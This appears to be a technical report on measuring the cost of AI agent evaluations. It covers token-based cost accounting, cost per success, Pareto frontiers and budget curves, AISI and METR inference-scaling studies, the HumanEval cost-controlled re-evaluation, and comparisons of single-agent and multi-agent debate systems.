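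The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate that depends on the benchmark and on how long ago a model first reached that score. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The rate was 75-fold a year just after a score was first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

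Other estimates differ widely. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), an earlier analysis for Epoch AI, found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold. Zhu found that the list price per token, adjusted for model quality, fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

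Much of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI and Zhu measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score, which can fall through lower token use as well as lower prices. Zhu tracks the list prices of all models on sale, holding capability constant. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a fall, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and rely on token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

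In Zhu's data, the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, so nearly all the savings went to customers who switched to newer models. This weakens one objection to publishing costs in dollars, because a year-old figure for an agent may still be close to its current cost if the provider hasn't cut the price. But the figure may greatly overstate what a buyer now has to pay for the same success rate.

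### Publishing the token counts

*AI Agents That Matter* proposes that evaluators publish input and output token counts alongside dollars, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. The paper's authors built a simple web page on which readers could enter their own provider's prices. For today's agents the counts should also separate cached from new input. If a run uses u new input tokens, h cached input tokens and o output tokens, and the prices per million are P_u, P_h and P_o, then

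cost = (u·P_u + h·P_h + o·P_o) / 1,000,000

If a provider halves all its prices, the cost of the $2.90 run can be recalculated as $1.45 without repeating the experiment. A buyer whose provider offers no caching discount can set P_h equal to P_u, which gives a cost of $11 for the same run. If an agent uses several models, separate counts are needed for each model.

To calculate FLOPs from token counts, a researcher also needs the size of the model. The share of tokens that are cached depends partly on the provider and the timing of requests, so it may differ when the same agent is run again. And if lower prices would lead the developer to set the agent up differently, perhaps with more attempts, recalculating the cost at those prices gives the cost of a setup that nobody would now choose. Even so, token counts let researchers leave prices out of a comparison and let buyers calculate costs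 from the prices they pay.

### What belongs in the total

Leaving out failed attempts can hide most of an agent's cost. In the example at the start, Agent A spent $20 to fix 70 bugs, or 29 cents per success. Agent B also fixed 70 but spent $200, or $2.86 per success. If Agent B's developer counted only the attempts its checker picked, it would appear to cost 20 cents per task, the same as Agent A.

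The checker was free in that example. If it were a second model that cost 5 cents per result, it would add $50 to Agent B's bill. A checker that helps an agent choose its answer is part of the system, so a customer will have to pay for it. The benchmark's own grader is a cost of running the test, which an evaluator needs to budget for but a buyer can ignore.

Many tasks also involve paid web searches, rented computers or laboratory software. A developer who runs an open model on its own graphics processors (GPUs) pays no price per token, and must instead divide the cost of the hardware by the work it does. Suppose a GPU rents for $3 an hour and can generate 1,000 tokens a second. A million tokens cost 83 cents if the GPU is always busy, but $8.30 if it is busy a tenth of the time.

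How much development adds to the cost of each task depends on how many tasks the system will do. *AI Agents That Matter* separates fixed costs, such as a search for better prompts, from the variable cost of each run. One of its experiments used a search to find settings that kept an agent accurate with shorter prompts. The variable cost fell by 53% with the model GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B. Because the search itself cost money, the new versions became cheaper overall only after about 1,350 tasks. In general, the number of tasks needed to break even is the extra fixed cost divided by the saving per task.

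The choice of average matters because agents sometimes get stuck, which can make a few attempts cost far more than the rest. If nine attempts cost $1 each and a tenth costs $31, the median is $1 and the mean is $4. The median describes a typical attempt, but a buyer planning for 10,000 attempts needs the mean to estimate the total bill, which will be about $40,000. The buyer should also ask about the most expensive attempts.

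### Averaging over solved tasks

Some researchers count cost only on tasks that both systems solved, so that an agent can't gain an advantage by giving up quickly on hard tasks and lowering its average cost. But this also excludes the cost of every failure, which can reverse a ranking. The following example uses two invented agents on 100 tasks.

| Tasks | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | Solves all, $1 each | Solves all, $2 each |
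| 20 medium | Fails all, $10 each | Solves all, $4 each |
| 30 hard | Fails all, $10 each | Fails all, $4 each |
| Average cost on tasks both solve | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Average cost on all tasks | $5.50 | $3.00 |
| Cost per success | $11.00 | $4.29 |

Agent C costs half as much as Agent D on the tasks both solve, but it costs more overall because it runs until it reaches its limit on tasks it cannot do. A customer who could recognise the easy tasks in advance should send those to Agent C. Any other customer would do better with Agent D, which solves more tasks for less money.

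Averaging each agent's costs over its own successes doesn't solve the problem. Agent C would still average $1, while Agent D would average $2.57, partly because it solved 20 tasks that Agent C could not. Evaluators who report costs on shared successes should therefore also report costs for all tasks, as Si, Bi and colleagues do in an appendix to their robot comparison.

### Cost per success and other ratios

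Cost per success is total spending divided by the number of successes. If a system spends c dollars per task on average and has a success rate of s, its cost per success is c/s. This figure is useful to someone who can recognise a success at no cost, has plenty of tasks to choose from and loses nothing when one remains unsolved. A company that reports bugs for rewards might be in that position.

Most users are not, and for them the ratio can favour a cheap system that rarely succeeds. Suppose one agent solves 10% of tasks at a cent per task and another solves 80% at $1. Their costs per success are 10 cents and $1.25. Now suppose a programmer has to finish every task the agent fails, at $50 each. The expected cost per task becomes

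c + 50·(1 − s)

which is $45.01 for the cheap agent and $11.00 for the expensive one. Running the cheap agent repeatedly might help, but only on tasks it has some chance of solving.

Dividing accuracy by compute has the same weakness. In *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning*, Si, Lee and Bastani (2026) tested a system that switches between a small and a large model while solving mathematics problems, and reported accuracy per FLOP alongside accuracy and FLOPs. The small model alone had the best ratio on all three benchmarks, although no method was less accurate on any of them. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the small model scored 85.2% and the large model 94.6%. The switching system scored 94.5% with less than half the large model's compute, which is a good result, but its accuracy per FLOP was well below the small model's.

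Dividing accuracy by cost can favor useless systems, whatever units are used for cost. A program that prints the same guess for every question costs almost nothing to run, so if it is occasionally right, its ratio can exceed that of any useful system. The ratio also treats doubling the success rate and halving the cost as equally good, which few users would accept when the success rate is 2%.

### Fixed budgets and budget curves

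Another approach is to fix a budget and compare success rates. This gives a direct answer to anyone who has that budget, but the winner may depend on the amount. Suppose Agent E solves 40% of tasks at 10 cents per task, 50% at $1 and 52% at $10, while Agent F solves 10%, 45% and 75% at the same budgets. An evaluator who tested only at $1 would choose Agent E and miss Agent F's large lead at $10.

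A budget curve shows success at every budget in a range. The horizontal axis often uses a logarithmic scale because useful budgets can differ a thousandfold. On this scale, each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor. Agent E's curve is almost flat by $10, so more money is unlikely to help it much. Agent F's curve is still rising, so 75% is a lower bound on the success it could reach with a larger budget.

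To draw a curve of success rate against budget, evaluators can run the agent separately at each budget, which is expensive, or run it once with a large budget and record how much it had used when it finished each task. With the second method, the success rate at a smaller budget b is the share of tasks the agent solved using b or less. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. An agent that is told its budget is running low might skip an optional test or submit an unfinished answer that happens to pass. Si, Bi and colleagues used the second method for token budgets, and note that they did not rerun their agents with those limits.

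Evaluators also have to state whether a budget applies to each task or to the whole set. A limit of $1 on every task is stricter than a budget of $100 for 100 tasks, because the shared budget lets the agent spend 20 cents on an easy task and $5 on a hard one.

### The Pareto frontier

When each system has one cost and one success rate, an evaluator can plot the systems as points and discard any that are clearly worse than another. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

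| System | Average cost per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| P | $0.10 | 40% |
| Q | $0.50 | 45% |
| R | $1.00 | 70% |
| S | $1.20 | 65% |

System S is off the frontier because R succeeds more often and costs less. The other three are on it, but a user can do better than Q by mixing P and R. If the user sends each task to R with probability q and to P otherwise, the average cost is 0.10 + 0.90q dollars and the success rate is 40 + 30q percent. With q = 4/9, the mixture costs 50 cents per task, the same as Q, and solves 53% of tasks instead of 45%.

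On the graph, such mixtures fill the straight line between P and R. The upper boundary of all the points and their mixtures is the convex hull, and Q lies below it. *AI Agents That Matter* draws its frontier this way, which excludes a single call to GPT-4. It also removes a system only when a rival is significantly better on both measures, which guards against random differences between runs.

Mixing helps only when the budget limits the average cost per task. If the user cannot spend more than 50 cents on any one task, R may be unaffordable and Q may still be the best choice. A user who can detect failures can do better than a random mixture by trying P on every task and R only where P fails. This costs about 70 cents per task, if R costs the same on those tasks as on the rest, and solves at least 70% of tasks. It is therefore cheaper than using R alone and solves at least as many tasks.

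Users still have to choose a point on the frontier, based on how much a success is worth to them. Moving from P to R costs 90 cents more per task and adds 0.3 successes per task, so each additional success costs $3.00. R's average cost per success is lower, at $1.43, because it includes tasks that P could have solved for much less. P gives the larger net benefit if a success is worth $2 to the user, and R does if it is worth $5.

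## Experiments that vary the compute budget

The budget curves for Agents E and F were imaginary. To draw one for a real agent, an evaluator has to pay for attempts much longer than most benchmarks allow. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI did this with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI.

The models worked on five benchmarks. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro contains software repairs, and FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many disciplines. HealthBench scores replies to medical conversations against checklists that doctors wrote. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results on 71 cybersecurity exercises and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. Those results brought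 the total to 12 models, but only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven tests.

In the main experiment, each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five without. Models always received feedback in the cybersecurity runs. The token cap ranged from 5 million per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. The caps include the tokens an agent rereads at each step, so an agent with a 100,000-token record uses 10 million tokens in about 100 steps.

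When the record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model wrote. This technique, called compaction, lets an attempt continue when the full record would be too long for the model to read. The scaffold also ended an attempt if a second model judged that the agent had submitted the same answer three times in a row.

Every model had the same scaffold, instructions and limits, so a rise along one model's curve comes from extra tokens, not a better design. McFadyen and colleagues calculated success at smaller budgets from the attempts at the high cap, using the point at which the agent first submitted a correct answer. These curves can level off but never fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one.

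### Gains beyond the usual budgets

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their cap with success at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use. The cap was hundreds of times that budget on one benchmark but less than twice that budget on others, so the last column of this table gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (top of range) | Cap | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
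|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by almost as much as the average gain. The FrontierMath gain is especially uncertain because the experiment used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is between one and two more solved problems. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

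The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the cap was only 1.4 times the usual budget and all six models were still improving when they reached it. HealthBench scores did level off, with 600 times as many tokens adding about a third of a point. A model that answers medical questions without tools may have little to gain from working longer, though McFadyen and colleagues say the grader or the scaffold could also explain the plateau.

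In July 2026, AISI reported a much larger figure for software, an improvement of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. It did not specify whether this meant percentage points or a relative increase. The two results are compatible because they start from different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues started at the top of the range that published evaluations usually use, while AISI started near the bottom, which is about 0.9 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement AISI found therefore came within that range. A developer that tests at the bottom of the range could report a score well below what the same model achieves at the top.

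The usual token budgets for these two benchmarks are estimates, because the leaderboards limit time or steps instead of tokens. TerminalBench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the task, and SWE-Bench Pro entries stop after 50 to 250 steps. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens their own agents had used when they reached those limits. A model that generates tokens faster or uses more of them per step would give a different estimate.

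### Resubmitting an answer

Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from extra answers. Published scores are normally based on one answer per question, but these agents could keep submitting answers and got credit if any was right. The first answer was right about 24% of the time. Agents that were told whether each answer was correct eventually reached about 50%, a gain of 25.2 points. Agents without that feedback reached about 33%, a gain of 9.3 points.

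On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, resubmission added between 6 and 14 points on average, and feedback made no statistically significant difference.

Feedback seems to help mainly by keeping the agent searching. On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, successful attempts took slightly more submissions to reach the right answer with feedback than without it. Without feedback, agents tend to settle on one answer and repeat it, and 98% of such attempts on Humanity's Last Exam ended that way. The number of useful submissions varies by benchmark. Agents made 90% of their total gain within three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench they needed five with feedback and 14 without.

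Giving credit for any correct answer is generous to an agent without feedback, since a user would normally see only its last answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that found a correct repair tended to keep it. In a small trial, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

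### One long attempt or ten short ones

Researchers call one long attempt serial use of compute, and several shorter ones parallel use. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at equal total budgets. With 10 million tokens, for example, the agent could make one attempt of 10 million or ten attempts of 1 million each. The last column of the table below shows roughly how large the total budget had to be before ten attempts did better than one.

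| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, the agent works in a persistent environment, where it writes files, runs programs and builds on earlier steps. If it has too few tokens, none of its ten attempts gets far enough to succeed. The other two benchmarks involve only questions and answers, so even a short attempt can produce a complete reply.

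The figures for ten attempts are pass@10 scores, so achieving them in practice would require a perfect selector. An imperfect one could easily erase a lead of 2.8 points, as on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. The 19-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam could withstand more selection errors.

Grading errors could also inflate a score from ten attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues compared their grading model with two stronger ones and found that it had wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain the lead. The grader was much less reliable on HealthBench, where it scored 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high, on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, and 18% more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but that is true only of an average. Here an answer counted as correct if it scored above 0.38, and only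 one of the ten answers had to do so. Ten attempts give the grader ten chances to mistakenly score an answer above that threshold, so the HealthBench lead is probably too large.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even when a perfect selector chose among the short attempts. This may be because newer models are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes, which makes starting over less useful.

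*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes a way to judge when an agent should start over. It rates solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose one user collects ten independent solutions and another collects one. The best of the 11 is among the first user's ten with probability 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. Starting over repeatedly and keeping the best solution therefore gains 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

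The study tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents' solutions kept improving as the budget grew, but the gain per tenfold increase peaked and then declined. Once an agent's gain drops below 400, a new attempt is a better use of further tokens, if someone can identify the best result.

### How a cap changes estimates of progress

Budgets also affect how fast AI appears to be improving. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works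 on them.

AISI normally caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates their 80% horizon for cybersecurity tasks, so that results stay comparable over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, but acknowledged that the cap leads it to underestimate what models can do. Without the cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon.

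AISI later compared the 2.5-million-token estimates with estimates at 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours. The horizon of the best models of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

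The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's earlier account put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. The estimate therefore extends the curve beyond the tasks AISI had tested. METR similarly warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first because they generally need the most tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI looked at the successful attempt by any agent that used the fewest tokens. The tokens needed rose as a power of the time a human takes, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a ten-hour task needs about five to ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A fixed cap can therefore leave plenty of room for one-hour tasks while stopping every attempt at a ten-hour task before it can succeed. When the curve is fitted, those stopped attempts count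 as evidence that the agent cannot do long tasks.

AISI estimates that the task The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. These figures rise faster than the fitted power law. AISI notes that individual tasks vary a great deal around the trend, so the relationship is still too loose to set a budget for a particular task. AISI has tested only software and cybersecurity tasks.

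To find out what newer models do better, McFadyen and colleagues counted the tasks that each model solved in at least two attempts. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones. They also succeeded more often on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four benchmarks. AISI's claim that newer models gain more from extra compute holds clearly for the cybersecurity exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there is little sign of it on the other three benchmarks.

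### Budgets that fit the task

Some benchmarks now set budgets large enough for very long tasks. In *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and test its version against some examples. The final version must match the original's output exactly on all the tests, including hidden ones.

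Epoch AI says that many software benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. On MirrorCode, one attempt at a large program cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. In another attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, just short of the benchmark's standard for a complete solution. A $10 limit would have stopped the $251 attempt after about 4% of its spending.

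According to the overall results quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt, and four more had an attempt that passed over 99% of the tests. These figures take the best of many attempts, so they are not first-try success rates. The original programs may also have been in some models' training data. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised, so memorisation probably does not explain most of the results.

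Even budgets of this size can stop an agent before it finishes. The current Epoch AI leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks. The 19-day attempt would have exceeded the seven-day limit.

Individual attempts can be inexpensive even with a large token cap. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments with the security company Irregular. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved only at between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, so each further point took more tokens than the last. Even so, an average attempt with the 50-million-token cap cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. The total cost was high because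 a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success on difficult tasks at different caps. As the cap rose, the cost per success fell at first and then increased. At a very low cap, the evaluator pays for many attempts that stop before they can succeed, while at a very high cap, it spends much of the money on attempts in which the agent has already made a mistake it can't recover from. Raising the cap lowers the cost per success only while each additional success costs less than the average so far.

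AISI suggests choosing the budget at the lowest point of this curve. A safety evaluator may need a larger budget, because success can keep rising beyond that point, even though each additional success costs more than the average.

### Where more compute does little

METR found much smaller gains when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget at the time, but gains were modest beyond 5 million. METR concluded that the models it compared were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets. Some scores jumped near the end of the budget because the scaffold reminded the agent to submit its work before the tokens ran out, so attributing that jump to extra work would overstate the value of a larger budget.

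This does not contradict AISI's results. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, and a higher cap helps only if the agent can solve tasks that need more tokens than the old cap allowed. AISI cited METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own findings on cybersecurity apply to all software work. METR now checks, after six attempts at each task, whether the model had enough tokens.

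The benefit of more compute also depends on what makes a task difficult. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that were asked to improve another model by training it. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining tokens, roughly 11 million, added only 2.1 points. On harder mathematics, the gains soon leveled off. The agents kept refining their initial strategy even when the task required a different one, and more tokens did not change that.

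Longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports several conditions in which this happens, using tasks designed to reveal them. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning grew longer. Because the other tasks were designed to reveal the effect, they don't show how common it is in ordinary work. AISI's curves could not have detected it, since a success counted at one budget stays counted at every larger budget.

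Comparisons across many models also show scores levelling off as token use rises. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens models used. In every release period, the best scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and the runs with the most tokens often did not score highest. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different models, so it cannot separate the effect of extra tokens from other differences between the models. For example, a weak model that gives long answers would make extra tokens look unhelpful.

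The same time limit can also affect two models differently. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), where agents design the physical layout of electronic circuits, GLM-5.3 Flash reached the limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra never did. More time might have helped GLM-5.3 Flash, but results for the related model GLM-5.3 suggest that compute was not the only problem. GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million tokens per task and scored 0.48 on average, while GPT-6 Astra used 11.2 million and scored 0.75. Rerunning the slower models with more time would show how much of the gap comes from the limit.

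### What a flat curve leaves open

A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one, because the model may have reached the limit of its ability or the scaffold may be preventing it from using the extra tokens well. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and did not test methods that explore several approaches and drop the weaker ones. They therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what extra compute can achieve. Their scores are not directly comparable with published ones, because the study used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark and allowed resubmission.

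METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests how much the scaffold can affect results. With METR's usual scaffold, the model's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. With Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for programming, METR estimated it at less than an hour. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different style of work than METR's tasks require.

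## Elaborate agents compared with simple retrying

METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest that the scaffold can change what a model achieves. But an elaborate scaffold may score higher because it makes more model calls. Researchers can check this by using the same amount of compute to simply run the model again.

### The HumanEval re-evaluation

*AI Agents That Matter* broadened this check into a demand that evaluators control for cost. In April 2024, Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published coding agents, LDB, Reflexion and LATS, on HumanEval, the 164 short programming problems that OpenAI had used to test Codex. All three run their programs against the example tests in the problem description and try to repair any that fail. LDB traces the program's execution step by step to find the fault. Reflexion writes a note on what went wrong before trying again. LATS explores a tree of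 alternative solutions.

The three baselines do none of this. Retry prompts GPT-4 for a new program until one passes the example tests, up to five times. Warming does the same while raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5. Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The final score comes from a separate set of tests. The table gives averages over five runs of each agent.

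| Agent | Success rate | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| LDB (GPT-4 does both) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming and the best version of LDB had almost the same success rate, with no statistically significant difference. Compared with warming, that version of LDB cost 2.6 times as much, Reflexion 1.6 times and LATS 55 times. Reflexion and LATS did no better on average than a single attempt by GPT-4. However, the LDB version that used GPT-3.5 for debugging cost slightly less than warming.

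Retrying was cheap because it stopped once a program passed, and most programs passed on the first attempt. Warming therefore cost only 27% more than one attempt per problem. Escalation cost a seventh as much as GPT-4 alone but scored lower, because some programs from the cheap models passed the weak example tests and then failed the final ones.

Researchers had widely credited the gains of such agents to planning, reflection and debugging. Warming reached the same score without any of these, so the scores don't show whether these techniques help. Extra attempts were enough to produce the gain, but LDB may have produced its own gain by finding bugs. Testing this would require removing the debugging from LDB while keeping the number of calls the same.

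A better agent design also had little room to improve scores on HumanEval. GPT-4 failed only about 17 problems at the first attempt, and only 11 with warming. Every problem came with example tests, which many real programming tasks lack, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help on harder tasks, such as the software repairs in SWE-bench.

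Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *New paper* (2024), a blog post announcing their study, that plots of accuracy against cost had become increasingly common in the two months since they first posted the result.

### Paying for a design in advance

A more elaborate design can also save money if developers do the elaborate part only once. The search for shorter prompts described earlier used HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Kapoor and colleagues scored an agent on whether it retrieved all the articles it needed.

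The new search builds on DSPy, a programming framework that improves an agent by adding worked examples to its prompts. The examples raise accuracy, but the user pays for the model to process them with every question. With GPT-3.5, the new search found an agent that scored 50.9% at 17 cents per 100 questions, compared with 47.0% at 38 cents for the agent produced by DSPy's simplest method. With Llama-3-70B, the new search's agent was about two points less accurate than DSPy's.

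A break-even figure means little unless it is clear which alternative was used for comparison. The search cost $2.71 with GPT-3.5, while DSPy's simplest method cost 3 cents. At a saving of 0.21 cents per question, the extra $2.68 takes nearly 1,300 questions to recover. Compared with DSPy's more thorough method, which cost $2.70, the search recovered its extra cost after about nine questions.

### What a debate costs

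Much of the later work concerns teams, in which several models, or several copies of one model, divide a task or discuss it. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies that compare teams with single agents. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, five copies of a model answer a question separately and then debate it. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single attempt scored 67.0% and the debate 71.5%. A majority vote on the five answers given before the debate scored 74.7%, so the debate used extra compute and lowered the score.

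Even a vote among five attempts is far cheaper than a debate among five agents. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, with prompts of c tokens and answers of ℓ tokens. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other K − 1. The debate uses

K·T·(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·ℓ

tokens, while one independent attempt uses c + ℓ. With five agents, three rounds, 600-token prompts and 200-token answers, the debate uses 20,000 tokens, enough for 25 independent attempts.

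Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a debate with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. The debate scored 56.7% and used about as many tokens as 22 attempts. A vote among 16 attempts used 29% fewer tokens and scored 58.1%, though the 1.4-point difference in score could be chance. The debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts, which suggests that debaters tend to adopt each other's mistakes.

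*PACE* proposes a rule for interpreting such results. Researchers first declare which resources they are matching. If a baseline uses no more of those resources than the team and does at least as well, the result rules out a gain from teamwork over what independent attempts can achieve. If a baseline uses less and does worse, the comparison is inconclusive, because the team's extra resources may explain its win. A win is evidence for the team only if the baseline used at least as much, and even then it shows only that the team beat that baseline, not that it would beat every way of using a single agent.

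Under this rule, 51 of the 516 team configurations in the nine studies were ahead, 356 were not ahead and 109 were undetermined. In the five studies that reported both single-attempt and repeated-attempt baselines, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared against repeated attempts. Most of those 53 leads over a single attempt were small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these counts are a poor guide to how often teams help in general.

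### One agent or a team

Researchers who match budgets differ in what they match. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, at budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens.

The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, it scored 41.8% at 1,000 tokens, while debate, the best of the teams, scored 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the gap to the best team had shrunk to 0.3 points. Debate led by eight points at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because neither side had room for useful reasoning. Their budget excludes prompts, so reading each other's messages didn't count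 against the teams, which makes the single agent's results more impressive.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Agents write their messages from information they already have, so the messages cannot contain more about the answer than the full context does. A model that used its input perfectly would therefore do at least as well with the full context as with the messages. Real models use their input imperfectly, so a team might help when a single model misses relevant parts of the context. To test this, Tran and Kiela corrupted the context given to one model. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% a pipeline of agents working in sequence did better. The pipeline never pulled ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

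Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, 2026) tested six systems that automatically design a team of agents for each task or benchmark. The baseline was a majority vote among five attempts. On benchmarks of science, mathematics, software and web research, the designed teams usually did no better than the vote and cost up to ten times as much, including the cost of searching for a design. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the designs and found many agents with overlapping roles, and some teams that did little more than make repeated attempts and vote.

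### Tasks that suit a team

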